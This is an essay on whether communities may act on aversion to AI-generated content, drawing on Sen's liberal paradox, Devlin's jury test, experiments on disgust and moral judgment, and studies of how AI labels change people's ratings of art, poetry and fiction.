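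The same reason supports the town's authority over the letters its own cemetery sends, the books its library buys and the voice that announces its buses. It doesn't support authority over a letter that one family orders from a private funeral home, because the family next door can order a different one. This distinction explains why people accept a rule about roofs but would resent one about curtains. It isn't perfectly sharp, since enough private choices can change what everyone shares, as in the argument about suspect letters.

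A public can also act on its feelings without forbidding anything. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that governments may promote good ways of living but may not coerce people out of bad ones that do no harm. On his view, the town could pay a retired journalist to write to bereaved families who want a letter from a person. People who prefer AI letters would have to help pay for this through their taxes. Raz accepted that taxation is coercive, but thought it was justified when it gives people a better range of options.

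### Two people and one book

The economist Amartya Sen showed that even unanimity can conflict with a very small amount of personal freedom, so a defender of public authority can't assume that nobody could object if everyone agreed. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), Sen imagined two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel whose publisher had been prosecuted in Britain ten years earlier.

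Either Prude reads the book, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would like nobody to read it, but if somebody must, he would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it because, as Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) explains, he wants to corrupt Prude more than he wants to enjoy the book. His second choice is to read it himself, and he would hate it to go unread.

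Each man now gets one protected choice, which is whether to read the book himself. Prude would rather not read it, so society must rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". Lewd would rather read it, so society must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". As Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) shows, this puts Lewd reading first, nobody second and Prude last, so Lewd gets the book. But both men would rather Prude had it. "Paretian" in Sen's title refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto's principle that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too. That principle puts Prude reading above Lewd reading, which makes the ranking circular and, the essay on Econlib says, leaves the liberal society stuck. Sen proved that no rule for combining people's preferences can always avoid such conflicts if it respects unanimity, allows people to have any preferences,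 and gives at least two people one protected choice each.

The same thing can happen with an AI-written novel. Nora, who edits poetry, loathes AI prose. Her friend Tom, who hopes to become a novelist, enjoys it. Nora thinks the book would ruin Tom's style, and Tom thinks it would cure Nora's snobbery.

| | Nora's ranking | Tom's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Nora reads it |
| Middle | Nora reads it | Tom reads it |
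| Worst | Tom reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose a librarian has to decide who, if anyone, reads the only copy of a book. If Nora has to read it, she loses her choice to leave it on the shelf. If nobody reads it, Tom loses his choice to read it. If Tom reads it, the librarian goes against the one thing they agree on, that Nora should read it instead of him. Each outcome is worse than one of the others by a principle that sounds hard to reject.

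The circle depends on Nora and Tom having preferences about each other's reading, which Dworkin would call external preferences. If each cared only about their own reading, Tom would take the book and Nora would be content. They could also agree that Nora will read the book and Tom won't, but Nora would then rather put it down and Tom would rather pick it up, so somebody would have to watch them both. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a similar conflict in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, and argues that restricting which preferences people may have does not easily resolve it.

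Letting Tom read the novel seems the best answer, even though he would rather Nora read it. If his choice should stand despite a preference he shares, it should also stand despite the disapproval of 70% of his neighbours. This limits what a public may do about private reading, but not what it may do about the cemetery's letters. Sen's circle arises only if people have protected choices, and no resident has a private right to decide what the cemetery sends.

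### Does "AI" name one thing?

A town that votes on AI condolence letters knows fairly well what it is voting on, but a public that turns against "AI" may not know what it is rejecting. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that the word doesn't refer to any single thing. People use it for chatbots, data centres and imagined superintelligences, often without noticing that they have changed the subject. Experts don't agree on what makes something AI, and Luccioni and LaCroix think that the systems have no common nature and share a name only because of history and marketing.

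Luccioni and LaCroix give the example of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, who has said that the world will burn much more fossil fuel in the next few years but should "lean into AI" to deal with climate change. They reply that the programs most useful for climate research are mostly small predictive ones, while large language models are driving the construction of data centres. Huang is using the merits of one technology to excuse the harms of another. Protesters can make the opposite mistake, and some of their posters put killer robots alongside figures for the water that chatbots use.

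Luccioni and LaCroix conclude from this that policy aimed at "AI" will "systematically (and necessarily) fail". They point out that South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI by its imitation of human thinking, while the EU and the United States emphasise its autonomy. A Canadian bill did not define the "high impact systems" it was meant to govern, and it never became law.

Their argument is a serious problem for applying Devlin's jury test to AI. Suppose four jurors object only to a data centre near their homes, four only to fake videos of politicians, and four only to AI condolence letters. All twelve would vote to "stop AI". But if the judge asked about each thing separately, eight of the twelve would tolerate it.

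But the argument doesn't show that policy must fail. "Pet" isn't a biological kind, and it covers both goldfish and Great Danes, yet a landlord can enforce a rule against pets. The rule may be too broad, and it may be unclear whether a stick insect counts, but tenants can follow it. People can also object to a particular use without defining the whole class. A town could forbid its cemetery to send letters that a language model wrote, without needing a theory of intelligence. It would have to decide about letters that a clerk wrote and a model corrected, but every law has borderline cases. Devlin himself said that the law has to "trim the edges" of moral ideas, even the idea of murder.

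Luccioni and LaCroix largely accept this in their own proposals. They favour laws with specific targets, such as a British one on models that generate images of child sexual abuse, and more democratic input into how companies develop AI. They also welcome the EU's rule that providers must mark AI-generated content, which covers text, pictures and sound from many systems. If that rule can work, a policy can use the word "AI" and still succeed. A specific rule can also fail. An American executive order applied its reporting rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a precise threshold that Luccioni and LaCroix say was out of date almost at once. Their better suggestion is to copy the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose members took regular scientific advice and amended it as they learned more.

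### Is the opposition a moral panic?

Luccioni and LaCroix also say that talk about AI resembles a moral panic, in which public outrage far exceeds the real harm. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account, the press exaggerates a minor incident, public figures condemn a group of "folk devils", and the authorities bring in measures that outlast the panic. They argue that the panic over AI is "inverted" because the people raising the alarm are often the heads of AI companies. A warning that a company's product could destroy civilisation also advertises the product's power and distracts people from pollution, lost jobs and the use of artists' work.

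If they are right, some of the aversion fails Devlin's condition that the feeling should not be "manufactured". But they overstate how much of the alarm comes from the companies. Their introduction mentions warnings from some of the field's most revered researchers and open letters that thousands of people signed. A warning also isn't false just because a seller benefits from it. And they describe strikes, copyright lawsuits and local campaigns against data centres as reactions to real harms, so much of the opposition isn't a panic even by their definition.

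A public in a panic keeps its authority but has good reason to use it cautiously. Cohen's observation that the measures outlast the panic is close to Devlin's reason for wanting the law to be slow. A town that isn't sure whether its revulsion will last could pass a rule that expires after two years unless the council renews it. Several governments, including San Francisco, New York State and Thailand, have similarly put a temporary halt on data centre construction, which gives them time to find out whether the local power grid can handle the demand.

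### Legislatures, customers and online communities

A legislature has the least freedom to act on aversion alone, because it binds people who disagree and can punish them. It can justify halting a data centre by pointing to the land, water and electricity that everyone in the area shares, but it has no such reason for banning a kind of novel. A town council has more freedom over its own cemetery than over private funeral homes, because at the cemetery it is deciding what to send in the town's name, and people can still order something else.

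Customers need no justification for refusing to buy. In October 2026 a Chinese film, the first fully AI-generated feature to reach cinemas, failed at the box office. Luccioni and LaCroix take this as an early sign that audiences mind AI, though the film may simply have been bad. Audiences were free to skip it for either reason. Even John Stuart Mill, who opposed society compelling people for their own good, thought we may remonstrate with them, reason with them and entreat them, as the extract in Burra's reader shows. By that standard, a customer may tell her friends to avoid AI films.

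But a company acting on its customers' behalf doesn't have the same freedom they do. Authors have lost book deals, places on prize lists and jobs over suspicions that they used AI, and Luccioni and LaCroix say that these losses have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite writers. New writers are also at greater risk because they don't yet have a recognisable style. A reader may give up on a novelist because of a hunch, but a publisher that cancels a contract takes away somebody's income. It owes the novelist evidence and a chance to reply, however many readers have complained.

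An online community is in between. Its members chose to join, they can leave, and its rules apply only inside it. A forum for hand-drawn art may therefore refuse AI pictures, as a chess club refuses help from computers, without claiming that anybody has been harmed or that other forums should do the same. Moderators can settle borderline cases as they come up. The forum would go too far if it expelled a member for using a chatbot at work, since the members don't share her job. If the forum grew so large that illustrators couldn't find work anywhere else, leaving would no longer be a real option for them. Its ban would then work more like a law, and the moderators would owe illustrators clear rules and a way to appeal.

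## Is the aversion disgust, and does disgust change moral judgment?

A town's residents can vote on their cemetery's letters whatever emotion moves them. But the dispute between Kass and critics such as Nussbaum and Kelly depends on how disgust affects people's judgment. Kass thinks disgust shows people that a practice is wrong, and his critics think it misleads them. Both sides assume that disgust helps produce moral judgments. Psychologists have tested this assumption by disgusting people with something irrelevant, such as a bad smell, and then asking how wrong they find somebody's behaviour.

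*On disgust and moral judgment* (Pizarro, Inbar and Helion, 2011) distinguishes three possible reasons why disgust and moral judgment go together. People may feel disgusted because they already think an act is wrong. Disgust may make them judge a wrong act more harshly (amplification). Or it may make them condemn an act they would otherwise have thought harmless (moralisation). Moralisation has the least evidence, but Kass's argument depends on it most, because people who had already decided that cloning was wrong would learn nothing from feeling disgusted by it.

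### Hypnosis, dirty rooms and bitter drinks

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised 64 people and told them to feel a sickening pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, and then to forget the instruction. The word was "take" for half of them and "often" for the rest. Everyone then read six short stories about people such as a shoplifter, a congressman who took bribes, and second cousins who had sex. Each story had two versions with the same meaning, one containing "take" and the other "often". Participants rated how wrong the behaviour was by marking a line, and the researchers converted each mark to a score from 0 to 100.

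The 45 people who had really forgotten the instruction gave an average rating of 73.9 when a story contained their word and 64.7 when it didn't. The hypnosis seems to have worked, because when assistants asked "Would you like to take a cookie?", people whose word was "take" took about half as many as the others. But the effect on ratings varied a lot between stories. Including the word raised the rating for the cousins from 43 to 68 but hardly changed the rating for a man who ate his dead dog.

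In a second experiment, the gap shrank to about 4 points among the 63 people the researchers analysed. The best evidence for moralisation in either experiment comes from a story added to this one, which involved no wrongdoing. In it, Dan, a student council representative, picks discussion topics that appeal to both professors and students. People rated his wrongness at 2.7 when the story lacked their word and 14.0 when it contained it. One participant thought he seemed to be "up to something", and another called him a "popularity-seeking snob".

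Other researchers used more ordinary methods. In 2008 Simone Schnall and her colleagues had people smell a foul odour, work in a dirty room, watch a film clip of an unflushed toilet or recall something disgusting, and reported harsher judgments each time. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) told 57 people that an experiment was about arm movements, then had them drink a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water while judging six stories that Wheatley and Haidt had used first. The tonic drinkers were harsher than the water drinkers by 1.09 standard deviations, so the average tonic drinker was harsher than roughly 86% of the water drinkers. That is a very large effect for one drink, and the analysis included only 15 tonic drinkers.

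### What happened when other laboratories tried

In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies in which researchers disgusted people before or during a moral judgment task. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations. This means the average disgusted person was harsher than about 54% of people who were not disgusted, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect. Researchers are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and when Landy and Goodwin allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.01. They add that many of the experiments had other flaws, so even 0.11 is best read as an upper limit.

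Tastes and smells had produced the strongest effects, so Eskine's result with the bitter drink might still hold. In 2020, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues reported eleven repetitions of his experiment, with 1,137 people in the United States and Europe, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. Participants rated the tonic 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, compared with 1.4 for water. But on the 100-point scale of wrongness, the tonic drinkers averaged 70.7, the water drinkers 68.9 and the fruit punch drinkers 71.3. Disgust probably doesn't explain the small gap between tonic and water, since the people who drank punch were harsher still.

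| Research | People | Source of disgust | Effect on judgments of wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and Haidt, first experiment | 45 | Hypnosis | 9 points harsher out of 100 |
| Wheatley and Haidt, second experiment | 63 | Hypnosis | 4 points harsher |
| Eskine and colleagues | 54 | Bitter tonic | 1.09 standard deviations harsher than with water |
| Landy and Goodwin | 50 studies | Many kinds | 0.11 standard deviations harsher, or −0.01 after correction |
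| Ghelfi and colleagues | 1,137 | Bitter tonic | 2 points harsher than with water, 1 point milder than with punch |

These replications rule out an effect close to the size Eskine originally found, but not a very small one. With about 380 people per drink, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations but would often miss one of 0.11. Ratings of the six stories were also only loosely correlated with one another, which makes small effects harder to find. A related claim is that disgust makes people behave less ethically themselves. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) repeated three earlier experiments on this claim with 1,239 people and found no effect in any of them.

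### May's comparison with tiredness

The philosopher Joshua May concludes that disgust at most makes an existing judgment slightly harsher. He compares it to tiredness. In one set of experiments, people judged wrongdoing a little less severely when the story was in an easy-to-read font, presumably because reading it took less effort, though the font has no bearing on whether an act is wrong. In contrast, when the psychologist Fiery Cushman varied whether a welder called Jenny meant to burn her partner's hand, average ratings of wrongness moved from near the bottom of the scale to near the top. May thinks beliefs about intention are part of how people ordinarily judge right and wrong, while disgust disturbs that judgment from outside.

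May also thinks disgust usually comes after the moral judgment. In *The Limits of Appealing to Disgust* (2018), he points out that people who give up meat for moral reasons find it more disgusting than people who give it up for their health. There is also some evidence that Americans became more disgusted by cigarettes after they came to see smoking as morally questionable.

May has better support for his view that the effect of disgust is small than for his view that disgust changes the severity of a judgment but not the verdict. For the second view, he relies on average ratings usually staying on the same side of the scale's midpoint. But Wheatley and Haidt's scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" wrong, so its midpoint doesn't separate right from wrong. Dan's average of 14 is also roughly what we would see if one person in seven rated him 80 and the rest rated him about 3. The comments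 suggest that a few people did condemn him. Still, this is one story in one experiment, with participants chosen because they were easy to hypnotise, so it would be rash to build a theory of moral knowledge on it.

If May is mostly right, people who condemn cloning would condemn it even without the disgust, which would undermine Kass's argument. May also has data that cast doubt on how common repugnance towards cloning is.

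His view raises a different problem for people who want to debunk objections by tracing them to disgust. Suppose a widow thinks AI condolence letters are wrong because they fake attention, and this belief makes her feel sick. Kelly's point about false alarms doesn't undermine her belief, because disgust didn't cause it.

May thinks his argument works best alongside Nussbaum's and Kelly's, and he seems right when a person's only argument is "it's disgusting." A critic can reply both that disgust is unreliable and that it probably isn't why the person objects. But the critic still has to find the person's real reason and answer it.

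### Could disgust matter more than the experiments suggest?

*Scents of right and wrong* describes a common theory that people use a feeling as information about whatever they are judging, especially when they haven't noticed where the feeling came from. Hypnosis hid the source of the disgust, but someone who drinks a bitter tonic knows why they feel disgusted and has no reason to blame a shoplifter for it. So the failed drink experiments may show little about how a person responds when the AI letter itself disgusts them. This is a good objection, and it applies to most of the laboratory work.

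May answers that disgust at the thing itself can influence people by drawing their attention to facts. If an employee spits in the boss's coffee, disgust may remind an onlooker that spit carries disease, but then the risk of disease is what makes the act wrong. He also cites an experiment by Daniel Wisneski and Linda Skitka, who showed some people pictures of aborted foetuses and others disgusting pictures of something else. The foetus pictures didn't change people's moral judgments about abortion, but people on both sides came to hold their views with more conviction. However, most adults made up their minds about abortion long ago, and disgust might have more influence over someone who has never thought about AI letters.

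Another possibility is that disgust affects only judgments about purity, such as those about sex, food and the body. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water. In their first study, the ice water produced the harshest judgments, which suggests that any discomfort can make judgments harsher. But in their second study, people with a hand in the vomit recommended harsher punishment for purity violations than for other wrongs, and people with a hand in ice water did the opposite. If this result holds up, it matters for AI only if people think of AI content as impure, which nobody has shown.

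An average effect of zero could also hide effects in opposite directions. *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* reports that disgust raised or lowered dishonesty depending on how easily a person is disgusted. But if the tonic had made half the drinkers much harsher and half much milder, their ratings should have been more spread out than everyone else's. In the largest of the laboratories that repeated Eskine's experiment, the standard deviation was 14.7 points for tonic and 13.8 for water. There could still have been small shifts in both directions, but probably not large ones.

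Surveys find that easily disgusted people are stricter about some things. *Body Odor Disgust Sensitivity Predicts Moral Harshness Toward Moral Violations of Purity* reports that people who are more disgusted by body odour judge purity violations more harshly. But the strictness could cause the disgust. Landy and Goodwin suggest that people who care a lot about rules may notice more unwashed neighbours and uncollected dog mess. Scott Clifford and Dane Wendell's test is closer to the case of AI because it included attitudes to genetically modified food and vaccines. As May describes it, easily disgusted people had different attitudes on most of the topics, but making people feel disgust in the laboratory had almost no effect.

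### When people say "disgusting", do they mean "infuriating"?

All this assumes that people who call a wrong "disgusting" are reporting disgust. The psychologists Edward Royzman and John Sabini doubt this assumption. In a passage that Fileva quotes, they compare the word to "sweet", which has different meanings in "sweet taste" and "she has a sweet nature".

Facial expressions don't establish whether people feel disgust at unfairness. People who get an unfair offer in a money-sharing game use the same muscle above the upper lip as when they taste something nasty. But Royzman and Robert Kurzban reply that people may make this face to show others they disapprove. In an older study, judges watched secretly recorded videos of undergraduates smelling pleasant, unpleasant and neutral odours. They correctly identified the kind of odour only 37% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared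 with 76% when the students knew about the camera and posed.

Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015), in *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, found that immoral acts were associated mainly with anger. In a study with 40 scenarios and 400 participants, the correlation between disgust and immorality was only 0.22 after accounting for anger, so disgust explained about 5% of the remaining variation. In a second study, 90 people found scenarios disgusting when they involved things like blood or semen, and rarely otherwise, whether or not anyone in them did wrong. Kayyal and colleagues conclude that people often say "disgust" when they mean anger or dislike, and that immoral acts often happen to involve disgusting substances.

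Fileva accepts that people sometimes use the word "disgust" as a metaphor, but she thinks moral disgust is also a real emotion. One of her examples is Robert Harris, who murdered a teenager, ate the boy's hamburger and offered some to his brother. The brother vomited, which Fileva counts as physical disgust. But a reader can be revolted by Harris without feeling sick. That revulsion is at the wrong itself, and it resembles physical disgust much as the pleasure of an elegant theory resembles the pleasure of a painting.

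Fileva also suggests telling moral disgust from physical disgust by whether the feeling fades when the person's moral judgment changes. If a Chinese woman feels moral disgust at a Westerner who puts his parents in a nursing home, then decides that her reaction comes from her upbringing, the feeling will tend to fade. A man who stops believing that gay relationships are wrong may still feel physical disgust at the sight of two men kissing.

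Moral disgust probably does exist, since "anger" doesn't seem the right word for how people feel about someone who sells a murder victim's clothes on eBay. But according to Fileva, feeling moral disgust requires judging, at least tacitly, that something is wrong. So the existence of moral disgust doesn't show that disgust comes before the moral judgment, as Kass's argument requires.

A funeral director has a practical reason to care whether families are angry about AI letters or physically disgusted by them. An apology and an honest label may satisfy families who are angry, but families who are disgusted may just want the letters out of the house.

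### What people express about AI

Li and Banks had no category for disgust when they sorted their 516 Reddit posts and comments, although the word "slop" suggests it. They placed 305 under faults in the content, 110 under complaints about platforms, 103 under blame and resistance, and 80 under enjoyment or nostalgia, with some in more than one group. Only 35 objected to content because it came from AI, while 68 expressed enjoyment, including one person who called a video of disasters their "favorite brand of AI slop".

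Much of the material sounds like anger. Li and Banks describe frustration, exhaustion, distrust and outrage at platforms that keep showing people videos they have tried to block. In 60 posts, users blamed particular people, including "grifters" who make the videos, advertisers, and Mark Zuckerberg, who had liked an AI image. Another 92 posts were about cruelty and other wrongs in the videos, such as kittens going into a blender. Such scenes might disgust anyone, but they would be just as disgusting in a hand-drawn cartoon, so that disgust would not be a response to the use of AI.

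However, the posts can't show that disgust is rare. Li and Banks studied what people think slop is, not which emotions it makes them feel. Someone who writes of "steaming heaps of trash" may feel ill or only annoyed, and people who felt queasy but didn't post about it aren't in the sample.

Ionela Bara, who studies how people judge art, has evidence that AI art doesn't provoke instant moral revulsion. In three experiments with 100 people each, she and her colleagues showed participants AI-generated pictures and asked, for example, how acceptable it was to make art with AI or earn money from it. Bara writes in Scientific American that people "don't yet have a knee-jerk reaction to AI art" and that they learn moral resistance over time. If so, the moral objection may come from what people have heard about AI. But ratings of acceptability don't show whether anyone felt disgusted.

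Anger and disgust do appear together in research on two other technologies, crime surveillance and hiring algorithms. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments in which 4,756 American adults received messages opposing one of these technologies on either moral or nonmoral grounds. Both kinds of message persuaded people. The moral messages also led people to see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong and made them less willing to compromise, while the nonmoral messages led people to see the issue less in those terms. In exploratory analyses, anger and disgust seemed to drive the increase in moralising, and a belief that the technology was expensive seemed to drive the decrease.

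This gives some support to the idea that emotion helps turn dislike into a moral objection, but little to the idea that the emotion is disgust. The researchers report anger and disgust together, and people who call a hiring algorithm disgusting may well mean that it makes them angry. The messages also contained moral arguments, which could have caused both the feelings and the change in attitude. Whichever emotion was at work, a group that wants a town to negotiate over AI may do better to talk about the cost.

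### Measuring disgust at AI content

No published study appears to measure disgust at AI content separately from anger and dislike. The survey by Friis and Riley that Roth cites comes fairly close, but it asked how "morally repugnant" people found automating various jobs, and that phrase combines a feeling with a moral judgment.

A better study could give all participants the same well-written condolence letter and tell half of them that AI wrote it. The letter would have no disturbing images, such as melted faces or suffering kittens, so any difference between the groups would come from the label. The researchers would ask separately about nausea, anger, sadness and boredom, because a single question about disgust would also measure anger.

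Researchers could also vary how much of the letter AI supposedly wrote. Someone who minds the missing effort should mind one AI sentence in twenty much less than a letter written entirely by AI. But disgust at contamination often depends little on quantity. Rozin's participants, for example, refused clothes that had been washed well. If one AI sentence spoiled the letter almost as much as twenty did, that would suggest disgust.

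To test whether disgust affects the moral judgment, the researchers could give half the readers an anti-nausea tablet and the other half a placebo. If disgust contributes to the judgment, those who took the anti-nausea tablet should be slightly more forgiving. The experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group to reliably detect an effect as small as Landy and Goodwin's 0.11. Finally, the researchers could tell everyone that the bereaved family had asked for an AI letter, and see who still felt sick after deciding nothing was wrong with it.

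## Do people object to the content or to its source?

Researchers have run many experiments like the one proposed for the condolence letter, using pictures, poems and stories. Everyone sees the same work, randomly labeled as made by a person or by AI. But the researchers usually ask participants how good the work is, not whether it disgusts them.

### The same work with a different label

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, found at first that telling readers AI was involved made no meaningful difference to how they rated creative writing. They changed their minds after running 16 experiments with about 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. Readers rated ChatGPT's texts 6.2% lower on average when they knew that ChatGPT had written them, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Nothing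 the researchers tried reliably reduced the difference, including describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the text as a collaboration with a person.

An effect of 6.2% is easy to miss in a small study. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read one of two very short stories by the AI model Claude. Readers rated the stories 4.72 out of 7 when the label named a human author and 4.52 when it named Claude. That gap is about 4%, with a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points either way, so the true penalty could be zero or the 6.2% that Raj and colleagues found. A third group saw no author's name and gave the lowest ratings, 4.37, though this could also be chance.

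The label did greatly affect how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They guessed it took 148 minutes if they thought a person wrote it, and 6 minutes if they thought Claude did. Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more.

The best summary for pictures is de Rooij's *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), which combines the results of experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024. The table has more effect sizes than studies because a study that measures several qualities produces several effect sizes.

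| What viewers judged | Studies | Effect sizes | Average effect of learning that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, brightness and other visual features | 6 | 16 | Small and negative |
| Beauty, awe and liking | 27 | 94 | Small and negative |
| Meaning, skill and creativity | 26 | 49 | Moderate and negative |

The results varied a lot between studies. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that the bias was stronger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries, and nearly disappeared in some settings. Perhaps the label draws more attention in an online survey than in a gallery, where visitors have much else to look at. De Rooij also warns that many of the experiments presented AI as an artist working alone, which isn't how most artists use it.

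Older participants showed more bias than younger ones, which de Rooij takes as a sign that resistance may fade. But Pew found the opposite pattern when it asked about the painting in June 2025. That was after the last of de Rooij's experiments, so young people's attitudes may have changed in between. Assuming that young people object less would be rash until somebody repeats the experiments.

Michael White and Rebecca Ponce de Leon's *Less Awe-some Art* reports five experiments with 1,598 people, including tests of the AI label's effect outside the laboratory. Petrova's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* (2026) describes the first, in which visitors to two art museums looked at AI-made pictures of suffering people, such as miners and survivors of natural disasters. The researchers told half the visitors that AI had made the pictures and told the rest that the artist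 was a person called Jamie Kendricks. Visitors who were told about the AI felt less empathy for the people in the pictures. The AI label had the same effect in a second experiment, in which human artists had made all the paintings. In a third setting, an office lobby, people who thought AI had painted a group of disaster survivors were less likely to give some of their payment to charity.

White thinks people stop looking for deeper meaning in a picture when they believe AI made it, according to Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed*. This would explain the lower empathy even if no one found the picture ugly.

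These experiments show that many people object to the source, at least a little, but they don't rule out objections to the content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that researchers who keep the real source the same for everyone can measure the effect of the label but not of the source itself. It also describes an experiment with human-written Airbnb profiles, in which people trusted the "AI" profiles less only if they believed they were seeing a mix of AI and human ones. So a label's effect can depend on what people compare the work with. For example, a family might accept an AI-written letter from a funeral home until they learn that another family got one written by the director.

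### When nobody says who made it

Researchers can test whether people object to the content itself by hiding its source. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery did this with poems in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024). They used five poems by human poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and five that ChatGPT had written in the style of other poets. The 230 participants who weren't told who wrote the poems rated the quality of the AI poems at 5.30 out of 7 on average, and that of the human poems at 4.18.

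Other participants saw a label on every poem, and half of the labels were false. Those who thought AI had written the poems rated them 0.81 points lower than those who saw a poet's name. The AI poems therefore gained 1.12 points from their content and lost most of that gain when they were labeled as AI. Some of the 0.81-point difference may reflect respect for famous poets, though, because the human label always named one.

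The raters' preference doesn't prove that the AI poems were good. The computer scientist Ernest Davis titled his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). Porter and Machery themselves suggest that people without expertise liked the AI poems because they were simpler, and thought the human poems were hard to understand because a machine had written them incoherently. An editor who dislikes AI poetry may therefore be noticing real faults that most readers miss.

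In a much larger test in autumn 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 by AI, and 11,123 readers judged which were which. The median reader got 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Readers were also asked to name their favourite picture and to rate AI art from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive).

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of the 9,152 readers who had named a favourite picture and judged who made it. These readers thought a human had made their favourite 76.6% of the time, while other readers thought so of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. Some readers call most pictures human-made, and some pictures look human-made to almost everybody. After allowing for both, Chen and colleagues found that readers were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their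 favourite. The figure was nearly the same for AI-made favourites (21.8) as for human-made ones (22.4), so readers weren't simply recognising famous paintings they loved.

| Opinion of AI art | Chose an AI-made favourite | Share of those who believed it was human-made | Chose an AI-made favourite and believed it was human-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most negative) | 47% | 80% | 37% |
| 2 | 53% | 78% | 41% |
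| 3 | 55% | 69% | 38% |
| 4 | 60% | 64% | 39% |
| 5 (most positive) | 60% | 56% | 34% |

Even the readers who most disliked AI art picked AI-made favourites almost as often as they would have by choosing at random from the pictures, 52% of which were made by AI. These readers were the most accurate group overall at telling AI art from human art, at 63.9%, but when their favourite was AI-made, they recognised it as AI only 20% of the time.

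For these pictures, the readers' dislike of AI art had little to do with anything they could see. But the readers had chosen to take a difficult test on a blog they followed. The organiser had also left out images with malformed hands or garbled text, so the result doesn't carry over to pictures with obvious faults, such as the exit sign that reads "expror".

It is less clear why people credit their favourites to humans. They may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person made it. Something else, such as a feeling that every detail is deliberate, could lead them both to enjoy the picture and to think a person made it. Some people may just want their answers to be consistent. The test can't separate these explanations, partly because readers named a favourite after judging all the pictures and could have chosen it from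 those they had already called human.

Porter and Machery's participants rated each poem before guessing its author, and they were still 11.5 percentage points more likely to guess a human for each extra point they gave for quality. This order makes it less likely that people simply chose favourites from the poems they had already decided were human, but a reader can suspect who wrote a poem while rating it. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which researchers draw people's attention to an irrelevant cause of their pleasure, for example by playing cheerful music and then mentioning it. People who were treating their pleasure as evidence of a human artist should then rely on it less.

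If people do assume that work they enjoy was made by a human, their aversion to AI content can look better supported than it is. Suppose a woman sees 100 unlabelled AI pictures and likes 40 of them. She takes 30 of those 40 for human work, but correctly identifies 45 of the 60 she dislikes. Of the 55 pictures she recognizes as AI, she likes only 10, or 18%. She would honestly report that she has seen plenty of AI art and dislikes most of it, and seeing more wouldn't correct her impression. McConnell and Kennett think experience makes intuitions more reliable, but that requires people to find out when they were wrong.

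### Is it prejudice to care who made something?

People may like the same picture less when it is labeled as AI-made. Kobe Millet and his colleagues come close to calling this prejudice in *Defending humankind*, which reports four experiments with 1,708 people. They think AI art threatens people's belief that humans are special, and that people defend the belief by rating the art lower. In one of the experiments, only participants who thought of creativity as uniquely human showed any bias, according to PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable if they are labeled as AI-made*.

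That finding could reflect prejudice, but it could also have a more respectable explanation. Someone who thinks bravery requires fear will call a firefighter brave, but not a robot that rescues the same child. Similarly, someone who thinks creativity requires having something to express will find a picture less creative on learning that a model made it. They may be wrong about creativity, but they are applying their view consistently.

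A more revealing test is whether the label changes judgments of qualities that don't depend on the source. A picture is no less colourful because AI made it, so viewers who see duller colours after reading the label are making a mistake. De Rooij found a small effect of this kind, although it rests on only six studies. The effect on meaning, skill and creativity was larger, and those can depend on who made the picture and how. The same is true of the guesses about writing time. Claude writes a short story much faster than a person, so readers who believed the label were closer to the truth about the effort involved. At least some of the penalty is therefore prejudice, but the largest part is on qualities that the source could be a good reason to judge differently.

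Forgeries are the usual example of how the source can matter. In the late 1930s a museum in Rotterdam bought a painting that leading experts had accepted as a Vermeer. In 1945 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed to painting it himself. The painting looked the same, but visitors could reasonably stop admiring it. They had admired it partly as something Vermeer achieved in the seventeenth century, and van Meegeren had only needed to imitate him.

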